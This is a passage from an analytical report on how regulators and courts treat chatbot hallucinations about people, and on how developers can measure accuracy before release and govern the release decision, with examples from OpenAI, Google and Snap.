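The ICO thinks developers should prevent uses for which their models are not accurate enough. They could restrict those uses in their contracts, or analyse how business customers use the model. Its suggestions for consumer services include labelling outputs, showing how reliable an answer is, and studying whether users understand and follow the information they receive. Such a study would have been a useful test of OpenAI's grey disclaimer, since a warning that few people notice is unlikely to change how they use the answers.

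Developers who responded to the consultation argued, much as OpenAI did in Canada, that the organisations and people using a model define its purpose and are chiefly responsible for accuracy. A respondent from the financial sector disagreed, saying developers are primarily accountable for the quality of the output. A law firm worried that if disclaimers were enough, developers might put less effort into making their models accurate.

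Some respondents, including a large developer, also said that nobody could verify all the personal data in a training set, because there is often no reliable record to check it against. The ICO accepted that verification has limits, but its *Accuracy of training data and model outputs* says that accurate training data can still reduce errors, even if it cannot stop a model from hallucinating. The ICO kept largely the same overall position and planned to update its main guidance accordingly. Its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* cautions that forthcoming data legislation might affect the ICO's views.

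The Canadian, EU and UK regulators all looked beyond the developer's stated purpose, but they gave different weight to warnings. In Canada, telling users about a model's limits is part of complying with the accuracy principle. The EU taskforce treated warnings as a matter of transparency, so developers that give them must still meet the duty of accuracy. The UK's ICO relies heavily on communication but also expects developers to control unsuitable uses. The taskforce's view best protects people described in false answers, but it gives developers the least guidance on what would satisfy the duty.

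### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia gave OpenAI's warnings much more weight in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had sued for defamation (false statements that damage a reputation) over a false answer that ChatGPT gave to a journalist, Frederick Riehl.

Riehl was researching a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. According to Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted parts of the legal complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Riehl already knew about the case and established within an hour and a half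 that the accusation was false. The ABA Journal reported that he never published it.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds:

1. The answer was not defamatory. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, given ChatGPT's statement that it could not open the link, OpenAI's repeated disclaimers and Riehl's own experience of the chatbot's errors.
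2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was.
3. Walters had no damages to recover. He conceded that the answer had not harmed him, and he had not asked OpenAI for the correction that Georgia law requires before a claim for punitive damages.

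The second ground bears most directly on testing before release. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. The judge replied that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, regardless of the care it took. She wrote that a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" under that standard (order quoted in Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

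OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not call anyone to dispute this. The court therefore never had to decide between competing accounts of how much testing was reasonable. Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to offer much guidance. He also points out that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because the company, as the market leader, largely sets that practice.

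### Why a court and a regulator can disagree about a disclaimer

In both proceedings, OpenAI described its warnings as prominent. In the Georgia case, according to the think tank AEI, it referred to "prominent warnings and disclaimers laced throughout the ChatGPT site". The Canadian investigators found the same kind of warning inconspicuous. The court's and the regulators' conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions.

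A defamation court asks what the reader understood, so a warning that the model may make things up is relevant because it makes readers less likely to take an accusation as fact. A privacy regulator asks whether the information is accurate enough for its purpose. A warning does not make false information accurate, and at best it discourages people from using the information where accuracy is required.

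The judge also had to consider a different reader: Riehl, a sceptical journalist who knew the lawsuit and had seen the warnings, while the regulators had to consider everyone in Canada who used ChatGPT, including people who had never heard of hallucinations. A disclaimer could be enough for Riehl but no use to a landlord who does not notice it.

Walters also had to prove fault and, for most kinds of damages, harm. The Canadian regulators did not need an injured person or proof of malice, and they could question OpenAI about its practices. The missing accuracy assessment is consistent with the expert's evidence in Georgia, since a company can lead its industry in reducing errors without measuring how often its product is wrong about people. But leading the industry is a weaker defence under PIPEDA, which does not excuse a breach just because a company followed industry standards.

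A future plaintiff might use the regulators' approach to strengthen a negligence claim. Walters relied on OpenAI's knowledge that its chatbot made errors. Another plaintiff could call an expert to explain which tests were feasible before release, what they would have cost and which errors they would have revealed. The Georgia ruling rejects automatic liability for releasing an imperfect model, but it does not rule out a claim based on such testimony.

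### Later rulings

Germany's Regional Court of Munich took a stricter view of Google in May 2026, holding it directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had linked two publishing companies to scams. The court found that Google's system had confused them with other businesses (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

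The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported that the court rejected Google's argument that people could verify the information themselves. The court reasoned that an overview is new content produced by Google, unlike a conventional list of search results. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's answers. But the ruling is only a temporary injunction, and in June Google was preparing to appeal.

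In two American cases, people may have believed what they read. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware judge refused in July 2026 to dismiss a defamation claim by Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist (Adams, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools produced false statements that he had committed sexual assault and other crimes, and that the false statements continued after he repeatedly complained to the company. He says one person told him they believed a false claim that he took part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol.

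Google mentioned its disclaimer, but the court did not decide whether the disclaimer would defeat the claim. At this stage, Delaware courts assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably succeed. Google accepted, for purposes of its motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

The other case was brought by Wolf River Electric, which sells solar power systems in Minnesota. An AI Overview had wrongly told people that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive practices, and Wolf River took Google to court. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River documented several customers who believed the claim and cancelled their contracts. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million, and in January 2026 a federal court returned the case to Minnesota's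 state courts, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

Warnings may also carry less weight as models improve. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that the more people trust AI, the more likely they are to accept its answers without checking, whatever the disclaimer says. A court might then find it harder to conclude that a reasonable reader would have doubted the answers. Tedone expects the real test to come from cases with more reliance on the answers, wider circulation and greater harm than in Walters's case. If customers cancelled their contracts, as Wolf River claims, its case would have at least two of these features.

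## How can accuracy be measured before release?

A developer can estimate a model's accuracy by asking it questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. The result depends on which questions the developer asks, what it counts as a mistake and how it treats questions the model declines to answer. The Canadian report gives an error rate as low as 0.7% for one OpenAI model and an accuracy as low as 15.5% for another. These figures come from different kinds of test, so they do not show how much ChatGPT improved. Neither figure is a baseline for the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers about people at its release.

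### What the figures in the Canadian report measure

The regulators' figure of 20% to 50% inaccurate answers comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes nine internal tests on learning, technology, writing, history, mathematics, science, recommendations, code and business. GPT-4's answers agreed with ideal human answers about 70% to 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average, or roughly 51% to 61%, so it was wrong up to about half the time.

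The nine subjects tested did not include people. OpenAI had also made the questions adversarial, choosing ones likely to expose errors, so users asking ordinary questions probably saw fewer errors. The regulators' phrase "the answers provided by ChatGPT" is therefore broader than the test results justify. OpenAI told them that the tests were not meant to represent overall accuracy or accuracy about people. That objection was fair, but it left the company with no figure for either.

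When the regulators asked for evidence of accuracy about people, OpenAI pointed to an outside study in which ChatGPT had a hallucination rate of 3%, the lowest among leading AI services. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, the study tested only one task, summarising a document that the researchers supplied. A model can do this well with very little knowledge of the world, because the document contains all the necessary information. OpenAI's technical report calls errors in such tasks closed-domain hallucinations and false statements about the world open-domain hallucinations. A user who asks for a neighbour's biography without supplying any text may get open-domain hallucinations.

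PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test made up of questions and publicly available facts about people, designed to elicit hallucinations. Without web browsing, accuracy ranged from 15.5% for GPT-oss-20b, a small model, to 70% for GPT-4.5. The average across models was 41%, but this doesn't show how accurate any particular model is, and OpenAI's list did not include GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the lowest error rates, between 0.7% and 3.7%, for GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 model that reasons at length before it answers. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. These rates count individual claims within long answers. When the model could not search the web, it also answered 40% of the questions wrongly in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, according to the same system card. Both figures can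 be correct because a long answer about a well-documented subject contains many easy claims, while a short question can isolate one hard fact.

| Published figure | Model | What the testers counted | Subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% accurate | GPT-4 | Answers that agreed with an ideal human answer | Nine general subjects, with adversarial questions |
| 3% hallucination rate | ChatGPT | Hallucinations in summaries | Documents supplied to the model |
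| 15.5–70% accurate | Several, from GPT-oss-20b to GPT-4.5 | Correct answers to PersonQA questions | Publicly available facts about people, without browsing |
| 0.7–3.7% error rate | GPT-5-Thinking | False claims as a share of all claims | Concepts, people, places and biographies, with and without browsing |
| 40% hallucination rate | GPT-5-Thinking | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Short factual questions, without browsing |

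OpenAI also told the regulators that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 98% and 100% effective at keeping private or sensitive information out of their answers, but it did not corroborate these figures. The figures also measure blocking rather than accuracy, so a model could score well by refusing every request for a home address and still invent a criminal record for someone.

### Choosing the people

A model's accuracy about people is easiest to test on those with long encyclopedia entries, because the tester can check the answers quickly. But models also have the most training data about these people, so a model will score higher than it would on questions about someone less documented, such as a local dentist.

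Suppose 80% of users' questions are about famous people, and the model gets 3% of those wrong. The other 20% are about obscure people, and it gets 40% of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 40% = 10.4%. A developer that tested only questions about famous people would report 3%. If users began asking about the two groups equally often, the overall rate would rise to 21.5% without any change in the model.

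This complicates the Canadian regulators' recommendation that OpenAI establish "the general level of accuracy" of personal information in ChatGPT's answers. In the example, a landlord who reads that the chatbot is wrong about 10% of the time will trust it far too much when asking about an ordinary tenant. The developer would help the landlord more by publishing separate error rates for public figures, professionals with some online presence, and private individuals. It would also have to say how it assigned people to these groups.

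The questions should resemble the uses the developer permits, because the accuracy that the law requires depends on the purpose. A test for a chatbot that may help assess job applicants should cover employers, qualifications and alleged misconduct as well as dates of birth. Some questions should contain a false assumption, such as asking why a teacher lost a job that the teacher still holds. Others should challenge the first answer to see whether the model stands by a false claim, as ChatGPT did in the Canadian investigators' tests. *HalluHard* (2026), a public benchmark (a standard test that different developers can use), examines hallucinations over several turns of conversation.

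### Knowing the right answer

The tester needs a reliable record to compare a model's answers with, which researchers call the ground truth. Reference works are usually enough for a head of government. There may be no public record for a private individual, and a developer that compiled one would be collecting more personal information to protect people from errors about them.

Developers can recruit volunteers to check the model's answers about themselves. Volunteers know, for example, whether they ever worked for a particular company, so they can report errors that testers could not find by checking websites. They may not be typical, though, because people who sign up for such a study may be more visible online than others.

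Testers can also ask the model for biographies of invented people. The tester makes up a name, a town and an occupation, and checks that no real person matches them. The correct response is that the model has no information about the person, and any specific biography is a hallucination. This test takes few resources and exposes nobody's data, but it only measures whether the model invents facts about people it has no information about. It cannot show whether the model mixes up two real people with the same name.

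### Grading the answers

Human graders are slow, so developers increasingly use another model to grade. OpenAI used its o3 model to grade GPT-5's long answers in tests. First, o3 listed all the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the question. OpenAI then divided the claims into batches of ten, and o3 searched the web to mark each claim true, false or unsure.

The "unsure" category is a particular problem for claims about obscure people. If the grader finds no web page about someone, it can neither confirm nor refute a claim that the person once went bankrupt. Counting such claims as correct would hide many fabricated ones, and leaving them out would shrink the sample where errors are likely to be most common. A developer should publish how many claims were graded "unsure" and how it treated them.

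In a separate test using prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI compared its grader's judgments with those of people. The two agreed on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the error rates that developers now publish.

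Even a fairly good grader can distort a low error rate. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false, and the grader catches three-quarters of them but also marks 2% of the true claims as false. The measured error rate will be about 3.5%, and more than half of the claims marked as false will be true. Having people recheck a random sample of the grader's decisions, including claims it marked as true, would let the developer estimate the grader's mistakes and correct for them.

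### Searching the web

ChatGPT now searches the web by default, but many businesses that build on OpenAI's models do not give them a search tool, so the developer needs accuracy results both with and without search. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote biographies, 1.0% of its claims were wrong with browsing on and 3.7% with browsing off.

Web search matters more for accuracy about people than about general knowledge. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* compares seven models, without web browsing, on questions about concepts, questions about objects (a category that includes people and places) and requests for biographies. Every model made the most errors in biographies, where 3.7% to 37.7% of claims were wrong, compared with error rates of 0.8% to 5.9% for concepts. Depending on the model, the rate for biographies was about 3 to 16 times as high as for concepts. A developer therefore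 cannot assume that a model that is accurate on general knowledge will also be accurate about people.

With browsing on, the gap between error rates for biographies and for concepts was much narrower. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five models. Their error rates for biographies were between 1.0% and 5.7%, at most about two and a half times their rates for concepts. But these biographies were of notable people, who have plenty written about them. A search for a private individual may return nothing, or results about someone else with the same name.

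### Counting abstentions

An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer. It is neither correct nor false, so the accuracy and hallucination rates need not add up to 100%. The table shows how much this matters on PersonQA. It combines figures from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published in February, with figures that Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced in April from the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that every remaining response was an abstention.

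| Model and date of figures | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, February | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5, February | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
| o1, February | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| o1, April | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3, April | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini, April | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The published PersonQA rates appear to be shares of all questions, although OpenAI described the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". Every attempted answer is either right or wrong, so each pair of rates would add up to 100% if they were shares of attempted answers, and they do not. OpenAI explicitly uses shares of all questions in a similar table for SimpleQA.

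The two sets of results for o1 show why a single rate can mislead. Between February and April, its accuracy fell by eight points and its hallucination rate fell by four, so it appears worse on the first measure and better on the second. The main difference was that it declined to answer more often. Among the answers it gave, the share that was wrong hardly changed.

The comparison between o1 and o3 attracted headlines because o3's hallucination rate was twice as high. But o3 also gave more correct answers, since it attempted far more questions. Willison doubted that the result deserved so much attention and noted that OpenAI did not seem to have shared further details of the test. For a person named in a question, though, o3 was worse because it was more likely to give a false answer, and correct answers about other people do not make up for that.

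Published results for the same model can also differ. GPT-4.5 scored 78% in its own system card but 70% in the results OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators. OpenAI warns in the system card that figures for the model in use "may vary slightly" with updates and settings, but a difference of eight percentage points is more than slight. A developer that relies on an accuracy baseline should therefore record exactly which version it tested and how.

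Kalai and colleagues point out that ranking models by accuracy alone rewards guessing, and they illustrate this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. They report that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy by two points, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

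*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is one point at 50% and nine points at 90%. A model that is 80% confident should answer when the threshold is 50%, because it would gain 0.6 points on average, but abstain when the threshold is 90%, because it would lose one point on average by answering. If the one-point penalty were applied to their SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. Neither model was told of the penalty before the test, so these scores only illustrate the effect of the rule.

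A developer could set a low confidence threshold for answering trivia and a high one for allegations about a named person. It should still publish the abstention rate, because a model can avoid all hallucinations by refusing every question, which would make it useless. However, for questions about private individuals, a very high abstention rate may be the best result available.

### From claims to whole answers

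A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per answer. Suppose a biography contains 30 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false. The chance that all 30 are true is 0.99^30, or about 74%. About 26% of such biographies would therefore contain at least one false claim, which may be enough to harm the person described.

In practice, errors are not independent. A model that mistakes someone for a namesake may get the employer, the university and the home town wrong together. For a given error rate per claim, this clustering means that fewer biographies contain an error, but those that do contain more errors on average. The developer therefore has to measure the share of answers containing an error directly, rather than calculate it from the rate per claim.

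OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both kinds of rate for prompts typical of real conversations:

| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

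A gpt-5-thinking answer contains about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error, major or minor. OpenAI's figure of 4.8% is much lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster. A developer that publishes such a rate should explain how it distinguishes major errors from minor ones, since a wrong graduation year might be minor in a toast but major in a background check.

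The unit also matters when comparing system cards. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, released in December 2025, made errors in 0.8% of claims. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 for the newer system card and found a rate of 1.1%, so the like-for-like fall was about a quarter. Using the 4.5% that OpenAI originally published for GPT-5 would suggest a fall of more than 80%. Although GPT-5's per-claim error rate was lower in the newer results, its share of responses with a major error was higher, at 7.3% compared with the original 4.8%. The prompts, the grading or the model itself must have changed in between.

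### How many questions are enough?

Every test uses a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its result has a margin of error. If a model gets 10% of 1,000 randomly chosen questions wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 8.1% to 11.9%, a margin of ±1.9 percentage points. With 100 questions and the same error rate, the margin is about ±5.9 points. The usual formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of questions.

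This calculation assumes that the questions are independent. A tester who asks ten questions about each of 100 people has 1,000 answers, but they may be much less informative than 1,000 independent ones, because a model with no information about someone will tend to get all ten wrong. If the model gets either all ten right or all ten wrong for each person, the margin of error is the same as for 100 questions. Adding people is therefore usually more useful than adding questions about the same people. A developer that wants to report separate rates for famous and obscure people also needs a large enough sample of each.

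The margin of error matters most when a developer compares two versions or tries to show that a model meets a numerical pass mark, as some Chinese standards require. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that SimpleQA accuracy fell from 46% to 44% between the versions of 15 August and 3 October 2025, while the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Chance alone could explain changes that small on a test of 1,000 questions, but on a much larger test they might reflect a real decline that the developer would want to know about before releasing the update.

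Rare but serious errors need a different approach. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and the model never falsely accuses anyone of a crime. The true rate could still be close to 0.1%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no false accusations in 3,000 trials. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide three by the number of trials. At a rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that answered a million questions about people would produce about 1,000 false accusations.

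The Canadian regulators cited press reports of ChatGPT falsely linking people to sexual harassment and bribery. A random sample of everyday questions might not include any that prompt such claims. Testers can look for these errors deliberately by asking the model about scandals, lawsuits and dismissals involving people who have had none. The error rate would be higher than in ordinary use, as with the adversarial tests of GPT-4, but the developer would learn what kinds of false accusation the model makes and could try to prevent them before release.

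### Why obscure people are the hardest

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, describes two tests that used facts about Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation, which is a matter of public record. None got the title or the year right.

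Kalai and colleagues call a birthday an arbitrary fact because no pattern in other data reveals it. A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to a new word, but knowing a million birthdays does not help it work out another person's. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training data, a guess will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The developer cannot count the people missing from the training data, but it can estimate how often they will come up by counting the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen mentions of people's birthdays concern someone mentioned only once, there are probably many more people who have not appeared yet. Turing's estimate is that the next mention has about a 200 in 1,000, or 20%, chance of concerning someone new.

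Kalai and colleagues use this to set a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, they expect a base model, meaning one that has been through only the first stage of training, to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. In simplified form, their result is:

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − sampling terms − miscalibration

The sampling terms shrink as the training data grow. With 100 million examples, they come to about two percentage points for birthdays, so a 20% share would guarantee an error rate of about 18%. With a million examples, they exceed 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker. Miscalibration is a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the statements it gives a 70% probability are true. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training tends to make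 this mismatch small, because reducing it usually helps the model predict text better.

The result assumes training data without errors. Real data include mistakes, which the model can also repeat, so the actual error rate may be higher. However, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* found no statistical reason for a base model to get wrong the kinds of fact that tend to appear more than once in the training data, which would include Einstein's birthday.

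*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original 2023 bound guarantees nothing once the training data are large enough relative to the number of possible statements the model has not seen. In an experiment described in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), researchers deliberately miscalibrated models by shifting probability towards facts the models had learned well. The models then hallucinated less, which fits the theory, since it allows a miscalibrated model to fall below the minimum error rate.

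Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, so their mathematics is no excuse for false answers in a finished product. A developer can train a model to say that it does not know, although current models do this imperfectly. On AbstentionBench, a test with questions that have no proper answer, GPT-5-Thinking abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

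The theory also weakens one of OpenAI's arguments in the Canadian investigation. The company said that ChatGPT's answers were unlikely to include information about private individuals because such people rarely appear in the training data. This rarity is a reason to expect fewer leaks of true information, but it also makes a false answer more likely when a user asks about such a person by name and the model does not decline. A developer therefore has most reason to test answers about private individuals, even though it might be inclined to leave them out.

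### What recent results cover

Newer models score better on published tests, but those tests still mostly cover general knowledge and well-known people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the company changed some results in its launch announcement after publishing it. According to 0dev's *OpenAI repeatedly modifies GPT-6 Astra benchmark data following launch post*, OpenAI changed the listed hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%.

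An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". If that applies to the 4.2% hallucination rate, the noise is about as large as the rate itself. The meaning of the rate also depends on whether it counts claims or answers. If 4.2% of claims were false and errors were independent, about a quarter of answers with seven claims would contain at least one false claim, compared with one in 24 if 4.2% of answers contained an error.

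Developers also advertise relative improvements. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim*, professor-r considers the improvement credible but warns businesses against treating it as permission to use the model more widely. A business would need to know the actual error rates, because a 52.5% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

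Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead distinguishes factual hallucinations from input hallucinations, according to hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It also tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure. The false-premise and pressure tests would be useful for questions about people, since a user may ask about a crime that never happened and then insist that it did.

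None of these results shows how accurate a model is about private individuals. PersonQA comes closest, but it relies on publicly available facts, and OpenAI has published little about whom it covers. The biographies in the GPT-5 tests are of notable people. The federal privacy office nevertheless accepted that the GPT-5 results appeared to corroborate OpenAI's claim of fewer hallucinations, "including with respect to personal information". That is reasonable for public figures, but the results provide little evidence about whether the model hallucinates less about private individuals, such as a tenant or a job applicant.

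OpenAI could have measured a baseline for accuracy in 2022 without any of these newer methods. It could have chosen 200 people, some famous and some not, asked ChatGPT five questions about each and paid staff to check the answers. Any private individuals would have had to be volunteers. At five minutes an answer, checking all 1,000 would have taken about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. The margin of error would have been wider than ±1.9 points, because the answers about each person would be related. But the company would have known before the release whether ChatGPT was wrong about people 5% of the time or 50%, and how much worse it was on people who are not famous.

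## What governance must be in place before release?

An accuracy baseline can affect a release only if someone with the power to delay the release sees the results and has to act on them. Privacy laws in Canada and Europe require organisations to have policies and safeguards for personal information, and the GDPR and Quebec's act also require impact assessments for many projects. None of these laws expressly requires a developer to name the person who approves a model's release or to record that person's reasons, but a developer that does neither will struggle to show a regulator that it weighed the risks before release.

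### Seven structures and the evidence they leave

| Structure | Purpose before release | Evidence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible officer | Check the project against privacy law and raise problems with management | A written appointment and dated advice |
| Impact assessment | Describe how the developer will use personal information, what could go wrong for people and how to reduce the risks | Dated versions, with reasons for each risk rating |
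| Retention rules | Set how long to keep training data, prompts and outputs | A schedule and deletion logs |
| Staff training | Teach employees to recognise privacy problems and report them | Course materials, attendance records and the reports staff make |
| Red-teaming | Provoke harmful or false outputs so that the developer can fix their causes | The prompts, the outputs and a list of fixes |
| Release approver (a person or board) | Decide whether to release, restrict or delay the model | Minutes or a signed approval |
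| Record of the decision | Preserve what the approver knew and why they went ahead | A dated file that nobody can quietly edit later |

The responsible officer and the release approver have different jobs. Under the GDPR, a data protection officer advises the company and monitors its compliance, and may not hold another post that involves deciding how the company uses personal data. The approver therefore gets advice from someone with less of a stake in the launch. In Quebec, the person with the highest authority in a business is responsible for privacy unless they delegate the role in writing. This makes it easy to see who is accountable, but it means a chief executive could both answer for privacy and approve the release.

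Red-teaming cannot replace an accuracy baseline, because it does not measure how often ordinary users will see an error. Retention rules also need care, because a developer that deletes its test prompts and results too early destroys its evidence of testing.

A useful record of the release decision would identify the exact version of the model, the test results, the pass mark, the remaining risks and anyone who objected. The date the pass mark was set matters most. Suppose a developer decides in March not to release a chatbot if it gets more than 5% of answers about private individuals wrong, and in May it measures 12%. The developer could delay the release, or train the model to decline such questions and test it again. If it loosens the pass mark to 15% instead, a regulator who reads the file can ask who approved the change and why. Without the March entry, 15% would look like the original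 standard.

### What Canadian guidance and Quebec's act require

On 7 December 2023, Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy authorities set out nine principles, including consent, accountability and accuracy, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Principles for responsible, trustworthy and privacy-protective generative AI technologies*. The authorities ask every organisation that develops or uses generative AI to define roles and responsibilities for privacy, handle complaints, carry out impact assessments and revisit these measures regularly.

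Developers have further tasks. They should:

- use red-teaming to find inappropriate uses that they did not intend;
- commission independent audits that check the system's reliability and legal compliance and test its outputs for inaccuracies and bias;
- test whether outsiders could extract training data, if revealing it would affect people's privacy;
- tell business customers about known failures, especially where customers may use the system to make decisions about people;
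- have a way to update the model when they learn that its training data were wrong or out of date.

Under the principles, organisations should also set retention schedules for training data, prompts and outputs. Organisations should not keep information longer than they need to, but they should keep it long enough for people to ask to see it, particularly after a decision about them.

Under this document's accuracy principle, developers should disclose "known issues or limitations", but a developer that has never measured its model's accuracy will know of few. The audit would fill this gap, but it appears under accountability and has no deadline, so a developer could release a model first and commission the audit later. The principles also don't mention anyone approving the release or recording the decision.

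The principles also have limited legal weight. The authorities wrote "should" throughout, though they explained that applicable privacy law will require many of the measures, and they said the principles do not bind any particular investigation. The principles came out a year after ChatGPT's November 2022 release, so OpenAI could not have consulted them beforehand. In their 2026 findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners cited the principles when explaining what the older statutes require on openness and retention. Their accountability recommendation was general. They asked OpenAI to update its governance, policies and staff training to reflect the other changes it was making.

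PIPEDA does not expressly require a private company to carry out an impact assessment, but Quebec's private-sector act does. Since September 2023, section 3.3 has required one for any project to acquire, develop or overhaul an information system that involves personal information. The business must consult its privacy officer from the outset, and the depth of the assessment should be proportionate to the sensitivity, quantity and purpose of the information. This duty is broader than the GDPR's because it is not limited to high-risk projects. Section 3.3 took effect ten months after ChatGPT's release, and Quebec's regulator based its accountability finding against OpenAI on sections 3.1 and 3.2, which cover the person responsible and governance policies. The finding therefore does not settle what an adequate assessment of a generative model would contain.

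### What the GDPR requires, and when

Article 24 of the GDPR requires a controller to take measures that ensure its processing is lawful and enable it to demonstrate this. The measures depend on the risk, and the controller must update them when necessary. Article 25 applies this duty from the design stage onwards.

Article 35 is more specific. If a use of personal data is "likely to result in a high risk" to people, especially when it involves new technology, the controller must carry out an impact assessment first. The assessment must contain four things:

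1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate;
3. an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
4. the measures the controller plans to take against those risks.

If a high risk would remain despite those measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before starting.

Article 35 requires any assessment to be done before processing starts, which for a developer usually means before collecting training data. An assessment finished just before a model's release could therefore be months or years late. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Google in 2024. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the commission is examining whether Google carried out any required assessment before it began training its PaLM 2 model.

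The GDPR does not require the assessment's predictions to come true. In a case about a similar duty on the police, the High Court of England and Wales said a controller must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". An assessment fails if it rests on something demonstrably false or is clearly lacking. It is unsettled whether "reasonable enquiry" into a chatbot's false statements includes measuring how often it makes them. There is a good argument that it does, because the controller must judge how likely each harm is, and without tests a developer can only guess.

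### Snap's My AI

The UK's ICO applied these rules to My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into its messaging app, Snapchat, using OpenAI's technology. Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023, released My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February, and extended it to all UK users on 19 April. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap dated its first impact assessment 24 February, the Friday before the Monday release.

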